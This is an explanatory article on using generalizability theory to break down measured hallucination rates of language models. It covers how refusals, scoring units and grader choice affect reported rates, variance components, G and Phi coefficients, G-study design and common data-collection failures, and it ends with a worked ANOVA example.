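# Using generalizability theory to break down measured hallucination rates

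## What a hallucination rate measures and what generalizability theory adds

A hallucination rate is the share of an AI model's answers, or of the individual claims in them, that are false or unsupported. Developers publish these rates when they release language models, and leaderboards rank models by them. Generalizability theory is a branch of measurement statistics that developed in psychological and educational testing. It splits the variation in a set of scores by source. Applied to hallucination rates, it separates real differences between models from differences due to the questions, the prompt wording, the answer format or the marking.

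In August 2025, OpenAI's model o3-mini-high ranked near the top of the public hallucination leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells AI search and question-answering systems. A detection program called HHEM-2.1 had found unsupported content in 0.8% of the model's document summaries. On FaithJudge, Vectara's newer leaderboard, o3-mini-high has a rate of 12.52%, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked below o3-mini-high on the older leaderboard but well above it on the newer one, with a rate of 6.65%.

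*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes two differences between the leaderboards. FaithJudge replaces the detection program with a large language model that works from examples of hallucinations marked by people, and it adds question answering and writing text from structured data to the original summarising task. Because the grader and the tasks changed together, it is impossible to tell from the published rates how much of the gap comes from stricter marking and how much from harder tasks. Running both graders on both sets of tasks would separate the two effects, and generalizability theory is largely a method for designing and analysing such comparisons.

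### What goes into the rate

When a model can say that it does not know, its hallucination rate depends on which questions are counted. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives results for 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult factual questions written by people. The model answered 60.1% correctly, was unsure on 12.9%, and got the other 27% wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore 27% of all questions, 31% of the questions it attempted, and 68% of the questions it either answered wrongly or declined.

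All three are defensible, and the last is widely used. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall, divides incorrect answers by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. This rate is meant to capture how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance. Oddly, a strong model that answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other two has a hallucination rate of 100% by this formula, but 2% over all questions.

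Refusals also complicate comparisons between versions of one model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources, so it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. A good part of the increase in wrong answers over all questions comes from the newer model attempting more questions, rather than from knowing less. Anyone quoting a rate therefore has to state how refusals were counted. The scoring rule can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that scoring without a penalty for errors gives developers a reason to train models that attempt every question.

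Whether a rate counts claims or responses matters about as much. Aigazine, reporting on OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2 Thinking, says that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. The two figures are compatible because a response usually contains several claims. If a response made ten claims, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being false, it would have about a 7.7% chance of containing a false one. Longer answers have more room for false claims. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, found that models with longer responses, such as Claude Opus at about 25 words, tended to produce more partly false answers than models with shorter ones, such as GPT-5 at about 8 words.

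Hallucination rates also differ in what an answer has to agree with. A *factual* error contradicts facts about the world, while a *faithfulness* error departs from material the model was supposed to work from, such as a document it is summarising. A true statement can therefore be a faithfulness error if the document does not support it. Both Vectara leaderboards report rates of faithfulness errors. *HalluScore* counted the two kinds separately and found factual hallucinations in 25.15% of GPT-5's responses and faithfulness hallucinations in 0.73%. One rate therefore cannot be inferred from the other, even for the same model on the same benchmark.

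These definitional choices change what the rate measures. An evaluator can make them and write them down. The statistical analysis deals with the variation that remains among measurements using the same definition.

### From one error term to several

Classical test theory, the older account of measurement error, models an observed score as X = T + E, where T is the true score, defined as the average over endless repetitions of the test, and E is error. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. An evaluator can estimate it by measuring the same models twice and correlating the results, but there are several ways to repeat the measurement. A second run on the same questions captures randomness in how the models generate text, a run on fresh questions captures variation due to which questions were drawn, and a second grader captures disagreement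 in marking. Each kind of repetition gives its own reliability estimate, and classical test theory can't combine them because it has only one error term.

*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) traces the newer theory to dissatisfaction with this undifferentiated error. In the founding article, published in 1963, Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser treated an observed score as one draw from a large set of scores that the tester would have accepted just as readily. The three extended the method to two sources of error in 1965 and, with Harinder Nanda, set out the full theory in the 1972 monograph *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Most researchers date the theory from the monograph, though *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020) points out that the work behind it was done mainly in the 1960s. *An Overview of Generalizability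 Theory*, a training module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, summarizes the change as replacing X = T + E with X = T + E₁ + E₂ + …, with one error term per source.

An early application shows why it helps to split the variance into components. Two interviewers each spoke to twenty survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored every interview for signs of anxiety. In the analysis that Shavelson and Webb reproduce, differences between survivors accounted for a variance of 1.84, while differences in how harshly the raters scored overall accounted for only 0.21. But the two interviewers drew out different things from different survivors, and that inconsistency accounted for 1.82, nearly as much as the differences the study set out to measure. A single reliability coefficient would have shown that the scores were unreliable, but not that better training for the raters would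 hardly have helped.

### The terms, applied to hallucination rates

The *object of measurement* is what the scores are meant to tell apart. For a leaderboard it is the model, written m. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also used models as the object of measurement in a generalizability analysis, but its outcome was safe behaviour rather than factual error. Such analyses of hallucination rates are still rare. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), the objects of measurement are the items that language models rate, so differences between the models count as noise. Reliability figures from the two papers measure how well scores distinguish different things, so it makes no sense to compare them.

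A *facet* is a feature of the measurement that the evaluator could have chosen differently. Five recur in hallucination testing:

- the question (q)
- the prompt wording (w)
- the answer format (f)
- the grader (g), meaning the person, AI model or rule that decides whether an answer is factually wrong
- the repeated run (r)

The last is easy to overlook. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a chatbot that is asked the same simple arithmetic question a hundred times under identical conditions and usually, but not always, answers correctly.

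A *condition* is one value of a facet. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) put each question to models under four instruction wordings, one of which asked only for a concise answer. That wording is one condition of w. The study also combined every instruction with every other alteration of the input, so the two facets are *crossed*, meaning that each condition of one occurs with each condition of the other. One facet is *nested* in another when each of its conditions occurs with only one condition of the other. For example, questions are nested in subject areas because a question about contract law belongs only to law.

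An *interaction* is variation that arises because a condition affects some models, questions or graders differently from others. *ClinEdge* (2026) gives a clear example, although its verdicts concern the handling of clinical cases, not hallucinations. Seven AI systems saw six patient scenarios in two formats, multiple choice and free response, with the same patient, image and clinical question in both. Of the 42 paired verdicts, 16 flipped between pass and fail. Ten flips favoured free response and six favoured multiple choice, a difference well within chance, so neither format was reliably easier overall. Comparing only the average pass rates would therefore miss most of the flips. For one patient with a degenerative neck condition, only one system passed in multiple choice, but all seven passed in free response.

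*ReactBench* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations about images, found accuracy of 19.1% to 28.4% on short-answer questions and 50.4% to 64.9% on multiple choice. Even the best short-answer result is far below the worst multiple-choice result, as we would expect if format had a general effect. Guessing presumably explains part of the gap, since a model is much more likely to guess correctly when the right answer is among the options it is given.

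The *universe of generalization* is the full set of conditions over which a result is meant to hold, such as all factual questions in medicine, in any reasonable wording, marked by any competent grader. A model's *universe score* is its average over that set. Cronbach and colleagues described it as the "mean score over all acceptable observations". Evaluators can never observe this score, so they use a measured rate to estimate it.

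How far the universe extends depends on who will use the result. A facet is *random* if its conditions stand for a larger set and *fixed* if they are the only ones of interest. A hospital that will always send questions to a model through one approved template can treat wording as fixed. The publisher of a public leaderboard has to treat it as random, because readers will phrase their questions in ways no evaluator has tried. Fixing a facet means that its interaction with the models counts as part of the differences between models rather than as error. The same data then look more dependable, but they support a narrower claim that covers only the fixed conditions.

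A *variance component* is the amount of score variance due to one facet, to the models, or to one interaction. If the verdicts on individual answers have a variance of 0.16 and differences in question difficulty account for 0.05 of it, the question component is 0.05. A *G-study* (generalizability study) deliberately varies several facets to estimate these components. An evaluator might ask ten models 200 questions, each in four wordings, and have two graders mark every answer. A *D-study* (decision study) is a calculation that uses the components to predict how precise a planned evaluation would be. It could show whether 500 questions with one grader would be more precise than 100 questions with three.

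### The one-facet case

The mathematics is easiest to follow with questions as the only facet. Let X(mq) be 1 if model m hallucinates on question q and 0 if it does not. Write μ for the average over all models and questions, μ(m) for the model's own average over all questions (its universe score), and μ(q) for the average of all models on one question. Then

X(mq) = μ + [μ(m) − μ] + [μ(q) − μ] + [X(mq) − μ(m) − μ(q) + μ]

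The first bracket is the model effect: how far this model's rate lies above or below the average. The second is the question effect, which is positive for questions that trip up models in general. The last bracket holds whatever is left. It contains the model-by-question interaction, such as one model having an unusual gap in its knowledge of Portuguese history, together with plain chance. With one answer per model and question, nothing in the data can tell these two apart; repeated runs can. Since the effects are uncorrelated, the variances add:

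σ²(X) = σ²(m) + σ²(q) + σ²(mq,e)

where e stands for the residual chance. An analysis of variance on the table of verdicts, or a similar method, supplies the estimates.

A published rate is an average over n questions, and averaging shrinks the error. How much error remains depends on what the reader wants from the rate. *Relative error* disturbs comparisons between models. *Absolute error* disturbs the level of a model's score. With every model answering the same n questions, their variances are

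relative: σ²(δ) = σ²(mq,e) / n

absolute: σ²(Δ) = σ²(q) / n + σ²(mq,e) / n

The only difference between the error in a model's rate and the error in a comparison of models is the question component, which cancels when one rate is subtracted from another. Suppose an evaluator draws a hard set of questions that adds five percentage points to every model's rate. A model whose universe score is 10% now shows 15%, and one at 14% shows 19%. Both published rates are wrong, but the gap is still four points and the better model is still ahead. Only the interaction between models and questions, which shifts some models' rates more than others', can change the gap. A strict or lenient grader has the same effect as a hard or easy set of questions, provided the grader is equally strict with all the models.

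The question component cancels only in a crossed design, where every model answers the same questions. If each model answered its own random set, one might get harder questions than another, and the question component would enter the comparison in full. NCME show that relative and absolute error are equal in that case.

Two coefficients put the error in proportion to the differences between models:

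G = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(Δ)]

The *G coefficient* is used for ranking models, and the *Φ coefficient* (phi) is used when the level of the rate matters, for instance when a buyer requires a hallucination rate below 5%. Both run from 0 to 1, and Φ never exceeds G. In an invented benchmark, models hallucinate on 20% of questions on average, with σ²(m) = 0.0025, σ²(q) = 0.05 and σ²(mq,e) = 0.1075. This value of σ²(m) means that the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of five percentage points. The table gives each error as a standard deviation, in percentage points.

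| Questions | Relative error | Absolute error | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

A hundred questions are too few here to rank models that lie three or four points apart.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, uses "generalizability coefficient" for a ratio with the question component in the denominator, and later also for the ratio without it. By the definitions above, the first ratio is Φ for a single question. Because the same name can refer to different ratios, readers of AI papers need to check a coefficient's denominator before relying on its name.

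In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy, and most models' net scores (a measure that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones) fell. The models had not become worse, so comparing an old score with a new one would have led to an error about level. On the same benchmark, the draw of questions made little difference to comparisons between models. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, with an average difference of 0.2 points. If both sets are random draws from one pool, that correlation is roughly the G coefficient for a set of questions.

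The figure is impressive but narrow in scope. The 86 models presumably range from weak to very strong, which makes σ²(m) large. The same error would give a lower G among the five best. A correlation between two sets of questions also can't be used to measure the effects of wording, format or grading if both sets share them, so it would stay near 0.99 even if another grader would have ranked the models differently.

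### Reliability and validity

A high coefficient means that a result would be much the same under other conditions from the chosen universe. The result could still be wrong, which is a question of validity. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that is reliable because its readings are consistent, even though they are always two degrees too high.

The counterpart in hallucination testing is a grader that repeats the same wrong verdict. If the answer key still lists a minister who has since left office, the grader will mark a hallucination whenever a model names the current minister, including on every rerun. With enough such questions, the ranking would also be wrong, because models with more recent knowledge would lose the most points. The differences between models would be large and repeatable, so G would rise even though the best-informed models were at the bottom of the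 leaderboard.

The two Vectara rates pose the same problem. A detection program such as HHEM-2.1 should return the same score each time it scores the same summary, so rerunning it on the stored summaries would reproduce the 0.8% for o3-mini-high. Getting the same rate again would not show that the program caught all the unsupported statements, and FaithJudge's developers built their new grader because they saw limitations in existing detectors.

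Generalizability theory can reveal some grading mistakes. If an evaluator makes the grader a facet and has several graders mark the same answers, mistakes peculiar to one grader appear as disagreement and count as error. This doesn't detect mistakes that all the graders share. For example, three language models that have learned the same popular misconception will agree with one another, which will raise the coefficients. To catch shared mistakes, the evaluator needs a check from outside the set of graders, such as experts who compare a sample of the verdicts with the original sources.

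## Designing the G-study

A G-study can estimate the effect of a facet only if that facet varied during data collection. If one grader marks every answer, that grader's habits affect every score, and there is no second grader to compare them with. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short science answers with correct marks fixed in advance and had an AI model grade them. A standard consistency coefficient was 0.52 for both the AI grader's marks and the correct marks, so it gave no information about the grader.

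An evaluator has to decide what to vary before running any model. The evaluator first settles the claim the study is meant to support, then chooses which facets are random and which are fixed, and then works out the conditions, the repeated runs and the cost. Most of the published advice comes from work on AI graders, safety tests and essay marking, and little of it from studies of hallucination. Its reasoning about design applies to hallucination more easily than its numbers do.

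### Start from the claim

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of twelve models gives the fewest false answers to factual questions in law, medicine, history and geography. The evaluator needs the scores to distinguish between models, so the model is the object of measurement.

A team that builds a labelled dataset of hallucinations must instead show that the label on each answer is right, so its object of measurement is the answer. Graders and their instructions are still facets, but differences between answers are now the signal, even those unrelated to which model wrote them.

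The same verdicts can be reliable for labelling answers but unreliable for ranking models. If half the answers are plainly true and half plainly false, graders will agree on nearly all the labels, and a coefficient with the answer as object will be high. Yet if all twelve models hallucinate at about the same rate, those verdicts can hardly rank them. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, criticises earlier applications of generalizability theory to language models for taking the item as the object, which assesses the quality of annotation. Anand's study takes the system as the object, although its AI graders scored the general quality of replies rather than factual errors.

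The evaluator also has to define what counts as a model. Anand's 42 "systems" were 14 models, each under three prompt configurations. Treating each combination as a separate system suits a buyer who chooses a model and a configuration together. A reader who wants to compare the models themselves needs the model as the object of measurement, and differences between configurations then become noise. On one of Anand's benchmarks, this change lowered the highest G coefficient possible with a single grader from 0.600 to 0.404.

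Refusals affect both the hallucination rate and the completeness of the data. If the rate covers all questions, a refusal scores 0 (no hallucination) and every model has a score on every question. If it covers only attempted questions, each refusal leaves a missing score, and models that refuse often are scored on a different and probably easier set of questions than models that rarely refuse. The design below uses the rate over all questions and records refusals separately, so that anyone can calculate the other rates later.

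### Decide which facets are random

A facet is random if the evaluation could be repeated with different conditions of that facet and still test the same claim. Otherwise, it is fixed.

Questions are nearly always a random facet, because the goal is to estimate a model's errors on more than the 200 questions it happened to be asked. Many published error margins nevertheless treat questions as fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) lists several benchmarks whose intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. OpenAI calculates intervals this way in its system cards and acknowledges that doing so "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

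Messing treats wordings as random too, which is necessary for a public leaderboard. The same analysis treats temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, as fixed because evaluators choose specific values instead of sampling them.

Graders are the hardest facet to classify as fixed or random. The argument for treating them as random is that readers want to know whether an answer is false, and one AI model's opinion is only a way to find out. Developers also retire models, so next year's evaluation may need a new grader. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two people and seven AI models mark essays by students of Chinese. They treated the raters as random because they wanted to generalize beyond those nine.

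Messing takes the opposite view and treats graders as fixed, because evaluators pick grading models deliberately and usually don't want to generalize to a population of models. It is also a little odd to call a handful of commercial products a random sample. Four of the seven AI raters in the essay study were versions of ChatGPT, which would be unlikely in a random draw from all competent AI graders. Assuming too broad a universe can also make intervals wider than necessary. Messing's 95% intervals allow for new graders, and in simulations where the target was a fixed panel, they contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

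For a published hallucination rate, treating graders as random seems the better choice, provided the evaluator states which graders would have been acceptable. Anand used nine graders but included three of them only to test the effect of grading: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of a model already on the panel. The six current models made up the main universe, and this choice determined whether some benchmarks reached the usual reliability threshold. A company that will always run the same grader in its own product can reasonably treat it as fixed.

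The case for treating format as random is weaker. Only a few formats are in common use, researchers don't sample them at random, and changing the format can change what a question tests. For example, picking a date from four options takes recognition, while writing it down takes recall. Messing advises making output format a separate design factor because changing it may affect how software reads the answer, or even what the test measures. Song and colleagues treated their two types of writing task, story narration and email response, as fixed because every version of the exam contains both.

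Reporting a separate hallucination rate for each of the three formats is more honest than averaging them and calling the result general. People would like a rate that holds however they ask for facts, but they ask in many ways, including inside requests for emails, tables and code, and three formats are a poor sample of that variety.

Some things that vary during a study don't belong in the universe of generalization. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, leaves out the division of essays into training and test portions because it would never occur in operational scoring. For one part of the scoring software, the study takes two positions on the universe of generalization. An evaluator who can't settle whether to treat graders as random or fixed could similarly analyse the same data under each assumption and publish both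 results.

### Choose the conditions

Alternative wordings must ask for the same thing, or the wording component will include effects unrelated to phrasing. Messing requires them to keep the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method constant. One of Messing's five prompts for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, failed this requirement because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off before reaching an answer. With the other four prompts, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Including the fifth prompt and marking the broken-off replies wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

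In hallucination testing, prompt wordings are most likely to stop being equivalent when one of them invites the model to admit ignorance. "Answer briefly" and "Give a short answer" set the same task, but "Answer briefly, or say that you don't know" sets a different one because it changes how often models refuse. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports that the share of labels in the "unknown" category was 0.02 under instructions that did not ask about uncertainty and 0.32 with an added instruction that did. Anyone who wants to study the effect of that instruction should make it a separate fixed facet.

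The evaluator can vary either the question's wording or the instruction around it, which leads to different designs. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* used 30 equivalent variants of its questions, which came from two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. These variants are nested in questions, because the seventh variant of a question about rivers has nothing in common with the seventh variant of a question about tax. An instruction such as "Answer the following question in one sentence" can be used with every question, so instructions are crossed with questions. Only the crossed design lets the evaluator detect whether one wording raises hallucination rates across questions. The worked design uses three such instructions.

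**Formats.** Each fact should appear in every format. If the multiple-choice questions covered different facts from the open ones, a difference in hallucination rates could come from the facts rather than the format. *Investigating Symbolic Triggers of Hallucination in Gemma Models Across HaluEval and TruthfulQA* (2025) provides an example of this design, converting question-answer pairs from two hallucination datasets into open questions, multiple-choice questions and an odd-one-out task.

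Some multiple-choice questions can't be converted to open questions because they refer to their options, such as those that begin "Which of the following". *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared 50 MMLU questions with and without options and found three that did this. Leaving those three out reduced the advantage of multiple choice from 8.8 to 6.0 percentage points. It is safer to write the open question first and add the options afterwards. If models may decline to answer the open question, the multiple-choice version also needs an "I don't know" option, or models that would have declined will guess instead.

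The worked design uses multiple-choice, short-answer and one-paragraph formats. A paragraph contains claims beyond the target fact, so graders should base their main verdict on that fact alone. They can count other false claims separately.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* used software to read the letter chosen in each multiple-choice answer and an AI model to grade the open answers. The differences it found between formats therefore include differences between scoring methods. To estimate roughly how much the scoring contributes, an evaluator could have the AI model grade a few hundred multiple-choice answers as well.

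**Questions.** The 200 questions are nested in four subject areas, with 50 in each. The areas are fixed because the claim names them. If they were meant to represent factual knowledge in general, they would be random, and four would be very few. Within each area, the evaluator should draw questions at random from a larger pool. Questions chosen because they seem interesting will probably be harder or stranger than is typical of the pool.

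All graders should grade the same answers. If each graded a different third, a grader who found many errors might be strict or might have received worse answers, and the data would not show which. Graders should not know which model wrote an answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* removed identifying details from responses before grading for this reason. AI graders should also come from outside the twelve models under test, so that no model grades its own answers.

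The wording of an AI grader's scoring instruction may also affect its scores. Zhu proposes testing this in a separate study with 210 responses and three paraphrases of the instruction, keeping the marking checklist constant. In the worked design, each grader has only one instruction, so "grader" means a model together with its instruction, and their contributions can't be separated in the grader variance component.

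### Decide on repeated runs

Within one format that needs no grader, and leaving subject areas aside, the variance of a single verdict has seven parts:

σ²(X) = σ²(m) + σ²(q) + σ²(w) + σ²(mq) + σ²(mw) + σ²(qw) + σ²(mqw,e)

The last term combines the three-way interaction between model, question and wording (mqw) with chance (e). Suppose a model gives the right year for a treaty under two wordings and a wrong year under the third. The third wording may have misled this model on this question, which would be an interaction, or the model may give a wrong year one time in three regardless of wording, which would be chance. One run per wording can't distinguish these explanations. With several runs per wording, the last term can be split into σ²(mqw) + σ²(e).

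This design can separate the interaction between models and questions, σ²(mq), from chance, which the one-facet design could not. Each model now answers each question in three wordings, and the average over them provides information that a single answer does not. As a rule, only the highest-order interaction in a design is inseparable from chance. *Knowledge without Wisdom* crossed four factors, with one score for each combination, so it had to leave the four-way interaction and the noise as a single component. In a simulation by Stanford AIMS Lab, treating the combined component as pure interaction badly inflated the estimate.

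When graders score the answers, results can vary by chance because the model might write a different answer next time or the grader might give a different verdict on the same answer. Running the model again measures the first kind of variation, and having the same grader mark the stored answer again measures the second. Anand measured the second kind by having every grader mark each response three times.

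As with Vectara's detection program, perfect agreement between reruns is not evidence of accuracy. In a pilot by Zhu, an AI grader gave 20 responses the same scores on two occasions, producing a coefficient of 1.000.

Repeated runs are still necessary when the temperature is set to zero. Messing cites work that found standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero, caused by the computing infrastructure. A zero setting can also hide uncertainty, because the model always takes the most probable next word even when several were almost equally likely. The runs should use the same settings that users will have.

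Anand added a check for false alarms. Twelve of the systems answered the questions two more times under identical settings, which gave pairs of runs with a true difference of zero. If the measured difference within such a pair exceeds an evaluation's margin of error, that margin is too small.

Repeating every question is rarely worthwhile. In the worked design, a second run on ten questions from each subject area adds 4,320 answers, which is enough to estimate how much the answers vary by chance. This chance variance is half the average squared difference between the paired verdicts, so it is 0.06 if the two runs disagree on 12% of pairs. Whether to repeat runs in the final evaluation is a separate decision, and Anand found one run best at every budget examined.

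### Count the cost

The choices so far give the following design.

| Feature | Conditions | Role | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (m) | 12 | Object of measurement | Crossed with all facets |
| Subject area | 4 | Fixed | Contains the questions |
| Question (q) | 50 per area | Random | Nested in subject area |
| Wording (w) | 3 | Random | Crossed with questions and formats |
| Format (f) | 3 | Fixed | Crossed with questions |
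| Grader (g) | 3 | Random | Crossed, but absent from multiple choice |
| Run (r) | 1, plus a second for 40 questions | Random | Nested in each combination |

The first run produces 12 × 200 × 3 × 3 = 21,600 answers. Software can mark the 7,200 multiple-choice answers against a key. The other 14,400 need three graders each, which makes 43,200 gradings. The second run on 40 questions adds 4,320 answers and 8,640 gradings. A fourth wording for all 200 questions would add 7,200 answers and 14,400 gradings.

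The number of gradings is the obvious thing to cut, especially if any of the graders are people. All three graders could mark the answers to 20 questions per area, and one of them could mark the rest. This needs 25,920 gradings instead of 43,200, and all three graders still mark the same 5,760 answers, which cover every model and wording for those questions. Dividing all the answers among the graders would need only 14,400 gradings, but it would again mix up the graders' strictness with the quality of the answers they marked.

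The returns from a bigger design diminish quickly. Messing compared 360 possible designs for a safety benchmark that measured harmful rather than false content. Using three prompts and three graders cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repeated runs cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduced the error by only another 5%.

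### Analyse a format that has no graders

Multiple choice has no grader facet in this design, so the three formats don't fit into one table of variance components. Copying each multiple-choice verdict three times, once per grader, would make the graders agree perfectly on a third of the data and understate how much they differ. Suppose one grader marks six percentage points more answers as false than the others do in both graded formats. Averaged over all three formats, that grader would appear only four points stricter, and the estimated variance due to strictness would be four ninths of its real size.

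It is better to analyse each format separately. The multiple-choice data vary by model, question and wording, which gives the seven components above. Messing's analysis of MMLU is a precedent, with no grader layer because answers are marked against a key. The short answers and the paragraphs also vary by grader, so each format has fifteen components, one for every facet and combination of facets.

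Multivariate generalizability theory combines the separate analyses by estimating a set of variance components for each condition of a fixed facet, along with the covariances between conditions. Song and colleagues used it for their two types of writing task. For hallucination rates, it would give each model a universe score in each format and estimate how those scores correlate across formats. A high correlation would mean that models rank in much the same order in each format, even if one format produces far more errors than another. Estimating the correlation requires testing the same models in every format, and using the same facts throughout lets the analysis account for questions that are hard in all three.

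The evaluator can keep the wordings crossed with formats by building each instruction from a shared opening and an ending that sets the format. For example, "Please answer this question" could come before "with the letter of the correct option" in one format and "in one short sentence" in another.

Software that marks multiple-choice answers can still be wrong. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports that, during a test of ready-made agent software, a faulty text-matching rule produced a spurious gap of 48 percentage points in factual recall. Reading the raw responses next to their scores exposed the fault. No variance component would have revealed it, because the rule was the same for every answer.

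### Three wordings are very few

A variance component for wordings estimates how much wordings differ in general, and three wordings give only a rough estimate. With n conditions, there are n − 1 degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information about the spread. If the conditions are drawn at random from a normal distribution and there is no other noise, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(2/(n − 1)) times the component, which is 100% of the component for three conditions, 71% for five and 50% for nine. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* had only two writing tasks per candidate, which left one degree of freedom for the differences between tasks.

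Zhu's simulation of three scoring instructions matches the formula. Across 200 simulated studies, the estimated component averaged 0.177 with a standard deviation of 0.183. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the Φ coefficient were 0.667 and 0.988, so two evaluators who ran the same study could easily reach opposite conclusions about whether wording matters.

Comparisons between models are better supported because they depend on the interaction of model and wording, which has 11 × 2 = 22 degrees of freedom with twelve models and three wordings. The estimate of this interaction is still uncertain by 30% or more, but it is usable. The spread of the models' universe scores is estimated from only 11 degrees of freedom, and adding questions will not change that.

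A small pilot can show where extra conditions are worth adding. Four models, 20 questions, eight wordings and three formats require 1,920 answers and, with three graders, 3,840 gradings. That is about 9% of the full design but includes more than twice as many wordings. If results barely differ between wordings, three are enough for the main study. If they differ a lot, the evaluator can add wordings and cut questions. Messing recommends a pilot that crosses the factors that vary in actual use, and reports that a small one gave the same general guidance as one eight times larger.

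The pilot's conclusions depend on the wordings and models it includes. Eight near-identical wordings will produce a small variance component whatever the models are like. Four models are also too few to estimate how much models differ, so the pilot should be used to choose conditions, and the full study to estimate the coefficients. The pilot also tends to reveal technical failures while they are still easy to fix.

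### Failures in data collection

Some services cache replies and return the stored copy when the same request comes in again. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeat gradings were at first cached copies, so the estimated noise was zero and the graders would have looked perfectly consistent. Anand caught the problem because the log held an identifier for each response, and a cached copy keeps the identifier of the original. Identical text alone doesn't prove that a reply is a copy, since a model may well answer "1648" every time.

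A length limit can cut an answer off before it reaches the point. About 15% of the responses in Anand's study stopped at the limit, which penalised wordy systems. This failure is easy to miss because all graders see the same truncated text and agree about it, so the effect looks like a real difference between models. In a hallucination test, truncation could raise or lower the measured rate, because the missing part might have contained the correct answer or a false claim. A cluster of answers at exactly the maximum length is the sign of this problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had used up their entire allowance.

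**Empty grader replies.** Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they give a verdict. Anand at first allowed enough output length for a score but not for the reasoning, so some graders returned nothing. A grader can therefore be missing from the data but still be listed in the description of the study. Counting each grader's valid verdicts will reveal this.

The losses are rarely random. In Zhu's study, 30 of 210 grader outputs were unusable, and two of the fifteen questions lost all their responses. At one pass mark, the grader's accuracy was 0.928 on the usable outputs and 0.795 if every unusable output counted as an error. An evaluator should report the number of unusable outputs and calculate the results both ways.

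A provider may answer with a different model version from the one requested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* discarded 2,000 responses because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. The model name in each reply usually shows the substitution, but some services just repeat the name in the request.

**Missing cells.** Those discarded responses were all the data for Gemini on one benchmark, which kept the model out of the generalizability analysis. Anand also cut incomplete data down to blocks in which every grader had scored every system on every item. In one part of the study, this reduced 12 systems to 11 and 24 items to 19. A table of counts for each combination of model, wording, format and grader shows such gaps, as long as refusals are coded separately from missing data.

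Small gaps can lead to much larger losses of data. If one model in the worked design fails under one wording, 600 of the 21,600 answers are missing, less than 3%. To restore a complete block, the evaluator would have to drop either the model, which brings the loss to 1,800 answers, or the wording, which brings it to 7,200 and leaves only two wordings to estimate a component from. Collecting the 600 answers again is usually better, if the same version of the model is still available.

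## Estimating the variance components

The variance components come from comparing different averages of the table of scores that a G-study produces. With one facet, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. In the invented example below, three models write long answers to the same four questions. Each score is the percentage of claims in an answer that the sources do not support, and no model refuses a question.

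| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 | 17 | 19 | 10 |
| Model B | 5 | 19 | 21 | 35 | 20 |
| Model C | 18 | 26 | 34 | 42 | 30 |
| Average | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 20 |

The models' averages are 10, 20 and 30, and the overall average is 20, so their squared distances from it add up to 200. Each model's average covers four scores, so the sum of squares is 4 × 200 = 800. Dividing by two degrees of freedom gives a *mean square* of 400. The question averages lie 12, 4, 4 and 12 points from 20, and each covers three scores, so their sum of squares is 3 × 320 = 960. Dividing by three degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 320.

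The residual is the observed score minus the score predicted from the two sets of averages. For model A on question 1, the predicted score is 10 + 8 − 20 = −2 and the observed score is 1, so the residual is 3. All the residuals for A and B are 3 or −3, and those for C are 0. The squared residuals sum to 72, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 12.

A mean square is not yet a variance component. Even if the three models had identical universe scores, their averages would differ a little because of the residual variation. The *expected mean squares*, which are the long-run averages of the mean squares over repeated studies, show how the components mix:

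E[MS(m)] = σ²(mq,e) + 4σ²(m)

E[MS(q)] = σ²(mq,e) + 3σ²(q)

E[MS(mq)] = σ²(mq,e)

Putting the observed values on the left and solving gives

σ²(m) = (400 − 12) / 4 = 97

σ²(q) = (320 − 12) / 3 = 102.7

σ²(mq,e) = 12

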